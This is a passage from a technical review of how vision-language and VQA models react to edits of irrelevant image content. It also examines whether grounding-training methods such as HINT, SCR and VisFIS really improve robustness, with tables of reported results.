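The same data could show whether well-grounded answers are harder to attack. They should be when the noise covers only irrelevant objects, because the relevant objects are enough for the model to produce them. But if the noise covers the whole image, badly grounded answers could be harder to attack, because some of them come from language priors and barely depend on the image.

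## Changing parts of the image that the question does not ask about

If attention confined a model to the relevant regions, changing anything else in the image would not change its answer. Reich and colleagues removed whole groups of objects, which produces images unlike any photograph. A milder test changes one thing the question does not ask about and keeps the rest of the scene.

### Removing objects from photographs

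Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, automated such edits. They used questions from VQA v2, a dataset whose photographs come with outlines of objects from 80 categories. For each question, they treated a category in the photograph as irrelevant if neither the question nor its answer mentioned it. They used a list of synonyms so that "lady" or "biker" counted as a person. They then erased every object of one irrelevant category with an inpainting network, which fills the gap with invented background.

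They erased objects only if the largest covered less than 10% of the image and the objects hardly overlapped anything the question mentioned. They also kept only questions to which all ten human annotators had given the same answer. The test set had 108,239 edited image-question pairs. To check the edits, they asked three people whether the original answer still held for 4,960 pairs on which at least one model had changed its answer. All three said yes for 91.3% of these pairs, so faulty edits probably explain only a small part of the changes.

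The researchers tested Show, Ask, Attend and Answer (which Sharma and colleagues had attacked) and SNMN (a successor to the modular N2NMN). They made a third model by removing the attention layers from Show, Ask, Attend and Answer.

| Irrelevant objects erased | Without attention | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answers that changed | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
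| Right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
| Wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 3.53% | 1.58% | 1.12% |

Attention seems to have helped. The first two models differ mainly in their attention layers, and the one with attention changed its answers less than half as often. But it was also more accurate, and a model that scores its top answer well above the others may change its answers less often for that reason alone. Even with attention, about one edit in thirteen changed the answer.

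Most of these changes would not be visible from accuracy alone, because the answers that went from right to wrong were nearly offset by those that went from wrong to right. Show, Ask, Attend and Answer lost only 0.7 points of accuracy overall on the edited pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues took changes from wrong to right answers as a sign that the models had relied on the erased objects. They argued that a random disturbance would almost never produce the one right answer out of 3,000. This overstates the case, since a model that abandons a wrong answer to a yes/no question for the other option will always be right. Their examples are more persuasive. When they erased a pink umbrella, for instance, the models correctly named the colour of a balloon. They also looked at attention maps for an explanation, but these were too diffuse to single out an object.

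In a second set of edits, the researchers erased one of the objects that a counting question asked about, provided that it did not overlap the others. The model's answer should then drop by exactly one. It failed to do so on 81.4% of the edits for the model without attention, 78.9% for SNMN, and 78.4% for Show, Ask, Attend and Answer.

These figures include pairs in which the models had already miscounted the original image. Show, Ask, Attend and Answer went from a right count to a wrong one on 31.7% of the pairs, and was right both times on at most 21.6%. So when it counted the original correctly, it miscounted the edited image at least 59% of the time. Attention made little difference here, perhaps because soft attention is poorly suited to counting.

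Adding edited images to the training data helped much more with counting than with irrelevant objects. For Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, it reduced counting failures from 77.7% to 45.9%, and accuracy on the original images fell by 0.6 points. For irrelevant objects, the share of changed answers fell only from 7.5% to 7.1%.

### Swapping the features of irrelevant objects

*SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced irrelevant objects instead of erasing them. It studied models that receive an image as a list of detected objects. The GQA dataset lists the reasoning steps for each question, which show the objects needed to answer it. The researchers treated all other objects as irrelevant context.

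For each context object, they made up to 20 swaps. Ten used features of an object from a similar class, such as a car for a bus, and ten used features of an object of the same class with different attributes, such as a yellow bus for a red one. They swapped one object at a time and ran the model after each swap. They counted a correct answer as reliant on context if any swap changed it.

By this measure, 45% of the transformer MCAN's correct answers relied on context. In one photograph, turning a tennis ball into a football changed the answer about the colour of a woman's dress from orange to white.

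The criterion is strict because a question fails if any swap changes the answer, and an image with 30 context objects gets 600 swaps. If each swap had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the answer, 45% of the questions would fail. Half as many swaps would then give 26%, but the researchers found 38%. The failures are therefore concentrated in a group of fragile questions. The measured 45% is still not comparable with the 7.85% for erased objects, which is an average over single edits. The 45% also includes swaps with random classes, which the researchers used when an object had too few similar classes. Without these swaps, the figure is 40%.

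Gupta and colleagues suspected that models lean on context because the detector describes the relevant objects poorly. To test this, they trained the same models on "perfect sight", meaning human annotations of each object's class, attributes and position. They also trained versions while swapping about half of the context objects at random.

| Model and input | Accuracy | Correct answers changed by a swap | Right under every swap |
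|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, detected objects | 70.55% | 45.05% | 38.77% |
| The same, trained with swaps | 61.04% | 26.94% | 44.61% |
| MCAN, perfect sight | 90.34% | 16.40% | 75.53% |
| The same, trained with swaps | 88.10% | 11.65% | 77.83% |
| LXMERT, detected objects | 83.78% | 10.10% | 75.32% |
| The same, trained with swaps | 83.72% | 7.31% | 77.60% |
| LXMERT, perfect sight | 91.58% | 18.85% | 74.31% |
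| The same, trained with swaps | 91.45% | 17.34% | 75.59% |

Giving MCAN annotated objects instead of detected ones reduced the share of its correct answers that depended on context from 45% to 16%. The researchers concluded that most of this dependence came from imperfect perception, but the comparison may exaggerate perception's role. Detected boxes often overlap, so a box that counts as context may contain part of the relevant object. Annotated images probably also list fewer objects than a detector finds, so there are fewer swaps that could change an answer. Still, 16% of correct answers depended on context even when the input identified every object.

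LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on much more data, looks far more robust than MCAN with detected objects. But its pretraining data included the test images, and Gupta and colleagues advise caution about this result. LXMERT's advantage disappeared with perfect sight.

Training with swaps made every version less reliant on context, but it lowered the ordinary accuracy of MCAN with detected objects by 9.5 points. The share of questions that model got right under every swap rose by 5.8 points, so some of its ordinary accuracy had evidently come from context. Attention maps for a question about a camera show that LXMERT's attention shifted from the car and the trees to the camera after training with swaps, but this is a single example.

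### How these edits differ from optimised noise

Noise computed from a model's gradient forms a pattern that no camera would record. If it changes the model's answer, it proves that a damaging image exists close to the original, but such an image may never occur by chance. Agarwal and colleagues chose which objects to erase without using the model, and the edited images still look like photographs. A changed answer therefore suggests that, with ordinary images, the model uses objects that are irrelevant to the question.

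SwapMix lies in between. It needs no gradient, but it tries many swaps and counts the attack as successful if any one of them works. Each new feature vector comes from a real object, though not one in the original scene.

Pixel distance does not distinguish these edits from noise. If removing an object changes 5% of an image's pixels by 80 brightness levels, the root-mean-square change across the image is about 18, within the limit of 20 that Xu and colleagues set for their noise. Anyone comparing the two images would notice that the object is missing but would still give the same answer to the question.

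### When context is evidence

Models are sometimes right to use context. When Agarwal and colleagues erased the ball from a football pitch, all three models changed their answer to "tennis". A ball is good evidence of which sport people are playing, but the ball counted as irrelevant under their rules because neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. The models' mistake was not making enough use of the pitch and the players. The human check showed that people could answer without the erased object, not that the object was irrelevant.

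Context is most useful when the object is hard to see. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), removing the background helped vision-language models recognise clearly visible objects, but when the object was masked, the models could find hints in the background. Blurring the background worked best overall. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that the surrounding scene helped models identify objects that belonged there and distracted them from objects that did not. A model that ignored context would pass every test in which only the context changes, but would do worse on unclear photographs.

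A fair test therefore needs an object that is clear enough to settle the question. Context should not change the answer in that case, but it often does. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested counting on altered images of familiar subjects, such as the EU flag. Removing the background raised accuracy by an average of 21 points across five models. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that models tend to infer an object's colour from its surroundings, which are seldom good evidence for it. Gupta and colleagues had seen the same error in MCAN. When they turned a blue signboard green, the model's answer about the colour of someone's shorts changed from grey to green.

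A model may also react to traces that editing leaves in an image. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) found that when objects were pasted directly into photographs, models could respond by remarking that the image might be a composite, so they used a generative image editor instead. Objects associated with a different class from the target then hurt performance most, while objects that fit the target, such as a cage next to a bird, hurt it little or not at all. Editing traces alone would not produce this difference.

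Traces left by the editing are harder to rule out in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, because the size of the erased object hardly mattered. The model without attention went from right to wrong about 7% of the time when the object covered less than 1% of the image, and 8.7% of the time when it covered 9% to 10%. Small objects may matter as much as large ones, or any disturbance may be enough to change an uncertain answer. Erasing patches of empty background would help distinguish these explanations.

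*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) places the same bird on different backgrounds. It compares changing the type of background, from land to water or the reverse, with a control that uses another background of the same type. In three CLIP-type models, both changes shifted the bird's classification score, and changing the type shifted it 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the control did. The type of background therefore matters, but the control still produced a shift more than half as large.

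### Tests of current vision-language models

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the two tests with erased objects. It has 687 pairs of images, mostly computer-generated puzzles, in which a small edit changes the correct answer. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for both images in 9.2% of the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 78.6% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 81.2%. When the edit changed the number of objects, the figures were 3.4%, 85.6% and 84.9%. The best models follow a change in count far more reliably than the models of 2019 did, though the images are not comparable.

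For five models, the researchers also made edits of the same size in parts of the image that did not affect the answer.

| Model | Answers changed by a relevant edit | Answers changed by an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% |

Qwen3.6-Plus came close to the ideal, while GPT-5-mini changed its answer half as often for irrelevant edits as for relevant ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its answers being generally unstable. Asking the model twice about the same unedited image would show how much of the 40% is unrelated to the edit.

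*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 506 images, mostly from mathematics and science benchmarks, with true but irrelevant information added. People checked every image. The added information lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 81.6% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. Of GPT-5's wrong answers, 53% mentioned the added information, compared with 9% of its right ones. The paper concludes that models often use such information in their reasoning and go wrong as a result. But 11.3% of all GPT-5's answers were wrong and mentioned the added information, while its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so many of those answers may have been wrong anyway.

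Neither benchmark shows whether the distraction affects the answer through attention. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing up to five irrelevant images alongside the one the question was about. This leaves the relevant image unedited, so the models can't be reacting to traces of editing. Across three open models and five benchmarks, five extra images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average. Plain black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the images showed.

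Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. The right image received 23% to 39% of the attention from the question's words to the images, compared with 17% under an equal split, but the five distractors together received more. Likewise, in the traffic-light example, the light received the largest weight but the answer was wrong.

The researchers then blocked the text from attending to the distractors in the model's middle layers. This corrected 47% of the errors caused by the distractors and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between the images corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. Attention from the text is therefore one route by which irrelevant content affects the answer. The experiment does not separate the weight path from the feature path, because blocking a distractor both removes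 its content and frees its weight for everything else.

Huynh and colleagues also trained the model to give the same answers with and without the distractors. With five distractors, the share of questions it answered correctly under every ordering of the answer options rose by an average of 16 percentage points. The model did not get worse on single images, unlike MCAN after training with swaps. Although the training did not constrain attention, attention from the question's words to the distractors decreased in the middle layers.

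## Training models to look at the right regions

Huynh and colleagues trained a model's answers without constraining its attention. Other researchers have used human annotations to make a model depend on the right regions, hoping to make its answers more robust. Most measured success on VQA-CP, an out-of-distribution test.

### A test with different answer frequencies

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors") by re-sorting the questions in the VQA dataset. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the first version of the dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions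 is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. They also made sure the training set contained nearly all the words and answers a model would need for the test.

If $T$ is the type of question, as given by its opening words, and $A$ the answer, then

$$P_{\text{train}}(A\mid T)\;\neq\;P_{\text{test}}(A\mid T)$$

*MUTANT* (2020), which proposes a training method for such tests, writes the condition with the full question and the image in place of $T$. That is too strong, because the right answer to a given question about a given image is the same in both sets, and only how well guessing from the question type works changes between them.

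| Accuracy | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Model that receives only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

Both attention models lost more than 20 points, so attention had not kept them from relying on language priors.

VQA-CP therefore measures robustness to shifted language priors, not to altered pixels. Agrawal and colleagues write that they did not change the image distribution or study generalisation to other kinds of images. A model could score higher on VQA-CP just by answering "no" less often, which would not help it handle noise, a patch or an erased object. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed to do well on its test set, which makes high scores on it harder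 to trust.

### HINT and SCR

Two methods, HINT and SCR, dominated this line of work. Both take a trained UpDn, the model that attends once to a set of detected boxes, and train it further with an extra loss. Both also measure how much an answer $a$ depends on box $i$ by a gradient, which Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, define as

$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ik}}$$

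Here $v_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the box's feature vector. The sum measures how fast the answer's probability would rise if every number in the vector increased by the same tiny amount. HINT uses the answer's score instead of its probability.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, in *Taking a HINT*, took the human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected, which cover about 6% of the VQA data. They scored each box by comparing the average human attention inside it with the average outside. HINT then looks at every pair of boxes and finds the set $M$ of pairs that the model's sensitivities rank in the opposite order from the human scores. The training loss is

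$$\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big|S(a_{\text{right}},v_i)-S(a_{\text{right}},v_j)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}$ the ordinary loss. If people attended more to the bananas than to the stall behind them, the first term is positive until the correct answer is more sensitive to the bananas too.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the attention weights to match the human ranking, but this had no effect (39.4%). They argue that a model can attend to the right boxes without using them in later layers. The results of a leave-one-out test correlated at 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights. Reich and colleagues had better results with attention than with gradients for UpDn on GQA, so which measure works better may depend on the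 data and the test.

One of their own results makes it doubtful that better grounding explains the seven-point gain in accuracy. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention rose only from 0.007 before HINT to 0.06 after it.

SCR deals with a problem that HINT does not address. HINT makes the right answer depend on the right box, but a wrong answer may depend on that box even more. Asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, and the box that most influenced this answer contained a banana. Wu and Mooney first select a set of six boxes that are likely to matter. One loss penalises the model if the right answer is more sensitive to some box outside this set than to the best box within it, $v^\ast$. A second loss penalises wrong answers that lean on $v^\ast$:

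$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{B}} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^\ast)-S(a_{\text{right}},v^\ast)\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the right one. The weight $w(a)$ is larger for answers further in meaning from the right one, so "cattle" gets a small weight when the right answer is "cow".

The first loss alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.8%, and both losses together raised it to 49.5%. These results used written human explanations to help choose the boxes. Another version matched boxes to the nouns in the question and answer, with no human annotation of what mattered, and scored 48.5%. The human explanations therefore accounted for about one point of the roughly ten-point gain.

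Wu and Mooney also counted how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to $v^\ast$ than the right answer was. This fell from 35.5% of all questions to 19.6%, partly because the model gave fewer wrong answers. As a share of wrong answers, it fell from roughly 59% to 39%, which is still a large change, but in the same quantity that the loss had trained.

### Random cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human cues caused these gains. They trained HINT and SCR with the original cues and with three kinds of bad ones. Inverted cues replaced each importance score $s$ with $1-s$, so the models learned to rely on the boxes people had found least relevant. Fixed random cues gave each box a random score between 0 and 1, and variable random cues were redrawn on every pass through the data. All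 figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | VQA v2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn without grounding | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, variable random cues | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
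| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, variable random cues | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| Penalty without visual cues | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

The quality of the cues made almost no difference on the VQA-CP test. A model that learned to rely on irrelevant boxes gained as much as one that learned to rely on relevant ones.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Every version did worse on its own training set than the baseline. A model that fits the training set's answer frequencies less closely loses accuracy where those frequencies still hold, as in VQA v2, and gains accuracy where they have changed. The random cues are stronger evidence for this explanation than the lower training accuracy. The lower accuracy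 alone would not establish it, because a model that relied on the image instead of priors might also lose some lucky guesses.

The last row of the table tests the explanation directly. Shrestha and colleagues dropped the cues and added a term that treats every answer as wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{BCE}\big(P(A),\,A_{\text{true}}\big) + \lambda\,\operatorname{BCE}\big(P(A),\,\mathbf{0}\big)$$

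BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for this model, which scores each answer separately between 0 and 1. The gradient of the second term with respect to an answer's raw score equals the model's probability for that answer, so the term most strongly lowers the scores of the answers the model is most confident in. After training on VQA-CP, many of these will be common answers. With $\lambda = 1$, a model that minimised the loss exactly would halve all its probabilities but keep the same top answer, so the benefit probably depends on stopping early. Applying the term to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9%.

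### Where the gains came from

A breakdown by type of answer supports the same explanation.

| VQA-CP test accuracy | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn without grounding | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, variable random cues | 67.1% | 13.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, variable random cues | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
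| Penalty without visual cues | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, which explains how the baseline could do worse than chance. Answering "no" less often is enough to gain many points. Counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, hardly improved.

On the "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with human cues than with random ones, but on yes/no questions it scored 4.4 points lower, a difference that the overall scores don't show. Human cues may therefore have helped on open questions. But the penalty without cues did about as well on those, so perhaps the human cues only avoided harm that the random cues caused.

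Shrestha and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the versions of each method (all p-values were 0.3 or higher). This does not prove that the versions are equally accurate, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. For HINT, the gap between human and inverted cues was 0.2 points with a p-value of 0.3, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 points. The true advantage of human cues could then plausibly be as high as 0.6 points, out of a total gain of 8.1. Human cues may still help, but they cannot account for most of HINT's improvement on this test.

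The versions were equally accurate but did not get all the same questions right. HINT with human cues and each of the other three versions were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of questions. Those three agreed with one another in this way on 94% to 97%. The human cues evidently changed some answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

### Correct answers without proper grounding

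To check the grounding itself, Shrestha and colleagues defined a measure called "correctly predicted but improperly grounded" (CPIG):

$$\text{CPIG} = \frac{\text{correct answers whose most sensitive box is not among the 3 most relevant}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

With human cues, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded (CPIG, the share improperly grounded, was 70.2% and 80.2%). Both percentages were higher than for the versions with bad cues, so human cues improved grounding a little, but accuracy did not improve with it.

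The two percentages are not comparable, since the relevant boxes came from attention maps for HINT and from written explanations for SCR. With 36 boxes per image, as in Wu and Mooney's version of UpDn, a random choice would count as properly grounded about 8% of the time. CPIG also uses only one box and, unlike FPVG, relies on the gradient to identify it. Some answers that fail CPIG may have been grounded in a neighbouring box around the same object.

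### VisFIS: grounding must be faithful

Ying and colleagues accepted the criticism and designed VisFIS to pass the same test. VisFIS adds four goals to the ordinary loss. The model should answer correctly from the important boxes alone, be as uncertain as possible when given only unimportant ones, have near-zero gradients for unimportant boxes, and have gradients that match the human scores. They tested it on three datasets, again with shifted answer frequencies. One, CLEVR-XAI, contains computer-generated scenes in which the relevant pixels are known exactly.

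| Accuracy with shifted answers | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Random boxes masked in training | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

With random cues, accuracy fell instead of rising. With human cues, accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points on questions with unshifted answers, which would not happen if the method only stopped the model from relying on the priors. Human cues added 1.9 to 4.7 points over random masking, which is the fairest comparison because random cues actively mislead this method. In the same experiments, the HINT and SCR loss functions did not reliably improve on training without human cues. For VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues had excluded yes/no questions, which had accounted for most of those methods' gains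 on VQA-CP.

They argue that grounding helps only if the explanation being trained is faithful. They sorted four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful the model's explanation was and how well it matched the human one. Among the most faithful explanations, accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the poorest match to about 90% for the best, while the match made essentially no difference among unfaithful ones. This is a correlation, and easy questions may produce both good explanations and right answers. Still, a need for faithfulness would explain why a model can look at the right region without answering more accurately.

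VisFIS also comes closest to a test with perturbed inputs. Ying and colleagues compared a model's answer when given only the important boxes with its answer after they added a random number of unimportant ones. On CLEVR-XAI, the two answers agreed 77.9% of the time for ordinary UpDn and 91.7% for VisFIS. Training with random masking and no human cues reached 92.6%. Training on incomplete images was therefore enough to produce this kind of stability, and human cues about which regions mattered added nothing.

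### Reich and Schultz: the evidence must be in the input

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) criticises earlier tests mainly because a model cannot learn to use an object that its detector has missed. In the paper's GQA data, the detector correctly recognised all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions and about a quarter of the test questions. The usual cues were also inaccurate, because they marked any box in roughly the right place as relevant. Checking the contents of the boxes as well reduced the average number of relevant boxes per question from 5.4 to 2.6. If the detector labels the box around a cow as a horse, HINT trains the model to rely on a horse when it answers "cow".

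To correct this, they wrote a description of each detected object's name, attributes and position, so that they could read and edit it. In training, they corrected wrong descriptions of relevant objects and added missing ones, a step they call infusion, but they tested with the detector's unedited output. The figures below are for shifted answers and include only questions whose relevant objects the detector had described correctly.

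| UpDn, accuracy with shifted answers | Ordinary training data | Infused data, accurate cues |
|---|---|---|
| No grounding method | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Attention alignment | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

HINT slightly hurt performance with ordinary data, but with infused data every method helped, including direct training of attention weights, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless. Infusion alone added 6.6 points, more than any grounding method added on top of it, so improving perception in training helped at least as much as teaching the model where to look.

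The accuracy of the cues mattered too. When Reich and Schultz kept the infused data but returned to location-only cues, VisFIS dropped from 68.8% to 66.4% and HINT from 64.2% to 63.4%. This is a milder version of the random-cue experiment, but here bad cues did lower the scores. On VQA-HAT, they found no consistent benefit. Its images have annotations for only 80 kinds of object and none for attributes. Many of its questions also call for common sense, so it is less clear which objects an answer requires.

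Their other 2024 study, on the role of visual grounding, starts from a logical condition. In an ideal test,

$$\text{correct answer} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{correct grounding} \wedge \text{correct reasoning}$$

Under this condition, a model needs good grounding to answer correctly but also needs more than that, so better grounding may not raise accuracy. Reich and Schultz found that VQA-CP does not meet the condition, so higher accuracy on it doesn't necessarily mean better grounding. About 72% of UpDn's correct answers on VQA-CP were badly grounded according to FPVG, so random cues could have raised accuracy without improving grounding.

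On their stricter test, which edits an object's description so that the correct answer changes, infusion raised UpDn's accuracy from 16.3% to 64.4%. Almost all the correct answers were well grounded, and the answer frequencies in training had stayed the same. This is the best evidence that a model can learn to follow the relevant object when its content changes.

### No test with altered pixels

The studies of HINT, SCR, VisFIS and infusion did not test the trained models on images with altered pixels, so it remains open whether training models to look at the right regions protects them against such changes. Ying and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may hold only for box features. The closest evidence comes from Sharma, Kalra and Morency, who made three attacks less damaging by penalizing the gradient of the attention scores. However, this penalty trained the models to keep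 their attention stable without teaching them where to look.

These methods probably offer little protection from optimised noise, for two reasons. First, they retrain only the layers that use the object detector's output, not the detector itself, so they cannot repair features that the noise has already corrupted.

The second lies in the gradient sensitivity. An attacker who can change each feature of a box by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ will raise some features and lower others, whichever helps. The largest change in the answer's probability is then approximately

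$$\varepsilon\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ik}}\right| \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\big|S(a,v_i)\big|$$

If a box has two features with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3, the gradients cancel and $S$ is zero, but raising the first feature by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 still changes the probability by 0.06. Small changes to the background can therefore have a large effect even when its sensitivity is low. A high sensitivity for the evidence region does guarantee that some small change there has a large effect. HINT only compares boxes with one another, so it may work by lowering the sensitivity of irrelevant boxes instead of raising that of relevant ones.

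Training a model to look at the right regions is more likely to help when only the background changes, as when an umbrella is erased or noise is added only to irrelevant objects. The models that Shrestha and colleagues trained would suit a test of this, because they were trained with different cues but have nearly the same accuracy on VQA-CP. If the models trained with human cues kept more of their answers than those trained with random cues, the difference could be credited to grounding. The test should also include the model trained with a penalty that uses no cues, since regularisation alone might make answers more stable.

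## Current models that look at the evidence and still answer wrongly

HINT, SCR and VisFIS are training methods meant to direct a model's attention to the relevant part of an image. Many newer vision-language models already attend to the relevant region without such training, yet still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families and named it in the title of their paper, *Seeing but Not Believing*. They also developed a remedy that uses an attention map to edit the image before the model answers. Their test of this remedy on degraded images is some of the most direct evidence that attention can help when image quality drops.

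### Scoring a layer's attention

Liu and colleagues found that the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B attend mostly to the text. Later layers give the image more attention, though an average image token still gets less than an average text token. The first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few small areas. In the examples shown, these areas contain the evidence.

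To check this on many images, they used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each answer. They took the attention weights from the moment the model produces the first token of its answer, and averaged them over the heads of each layer. Let $E$ be the image patches that overlap an evidence box, $N$ the other patches, and $a_i$ the weight of patch $i$. The layer's score is

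$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|E|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in E}\sum_{j\in N}\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j]$$

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here it is the share of pairings between an evidence patch and a non-evidence patch in which the evidence patch has the larger weight. A score of 1 means that every evidence patch has a larger weight than every non-evidence patch, and random weights would score about 0.5.

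| Model | Mean AUROC, all layers | Mean AUROC, best 10% of layers | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 14, 15, 17, 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 18, 22, 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 17, 19, 21, 23 |

The paper says that "deep layers" find the evidence, but the layers that find it best are in the middle of the network in LLaVA and nearer the end in Qwen. In Gemma, a layer that finds it well appears every few layers.

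Liu and colleagues then separated right answers from wrong ones. In both groups, the deeper layers gave evidence patches more attention than other patches. Some of the wrong answers were refusals stating that the image did not contain the answer. In another wrong answer, the model seems to have connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver" because the words often occur together in its training data.

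These results have a possible flaw. Writing in a photograph may attract attention whatever the question is, just as the middle of the picture did in the human attention maps that Das and colleagues collected. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, corrected for this. They divided the attention map for each question by the map for a generic instruction to describe the image, which cancels out attention that a region gets regardless of the question. From this relative attention they computed

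$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\text{relative attention inside the answer's box}}{\text{average over all boxes of the same size}}$$

"MLLMs Know Where to Look" tested four models on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs. For each question, it divided the model's attention to the region containing the answer by its average attention to regions of the same size. This ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and about equally high for right and wrong answers. A user therefore could not tell from an attention map whether to trust the answer.

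Zhang and colleagues think the models found the text but could not make out its details. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7% of questions correctly when the text covered at least 5% of the image, but only 39.4% when it covered less than 0.5%. Adding a close-up of the small text raised accuracy on the latter group to 70.0%. "Seeing but not believing" is a misleading name for such cases, because the model attends to the right place but does not see it clearly.

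### A small share of the attention

Both measures are relative, so they can be high even when the evidence gets little of the total attention. Suppose an image has 100 patches and only one contains evidence. That patch gets 2% of the attention, ten others get 5% each, and the remaining 89 share 48%. The evidence patch outranks 89 of the 99 others, for an AUROC of 0.90, but 98% of the attention goes to patches without evidence.

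Measurements on a real model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show a similar gap. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) measured its attention on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution images. The boxes around the relevant objects received between 2.4% and 4.8% of the attention to the image, depending on the resolution. This is far more than the 0.17% they would have received from an even spread, but more than 95% of the attention still went to the rest of the image.

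A high AUROC or attention ratio therefore does not show that the evidence carries nearly all the weight, as the argument for protection requires.

### When attention predicts success

Attention does differ between right and wrong answers in some visual puzzles. For *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) generated 800 multiple-choice puzzles by computer, with tasks such as rotating a shape or folding paper. People solved about 80% of them, and the best models solved less than half. For 200 puzzles, the researchers measured how much attention went to the picture of the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning.

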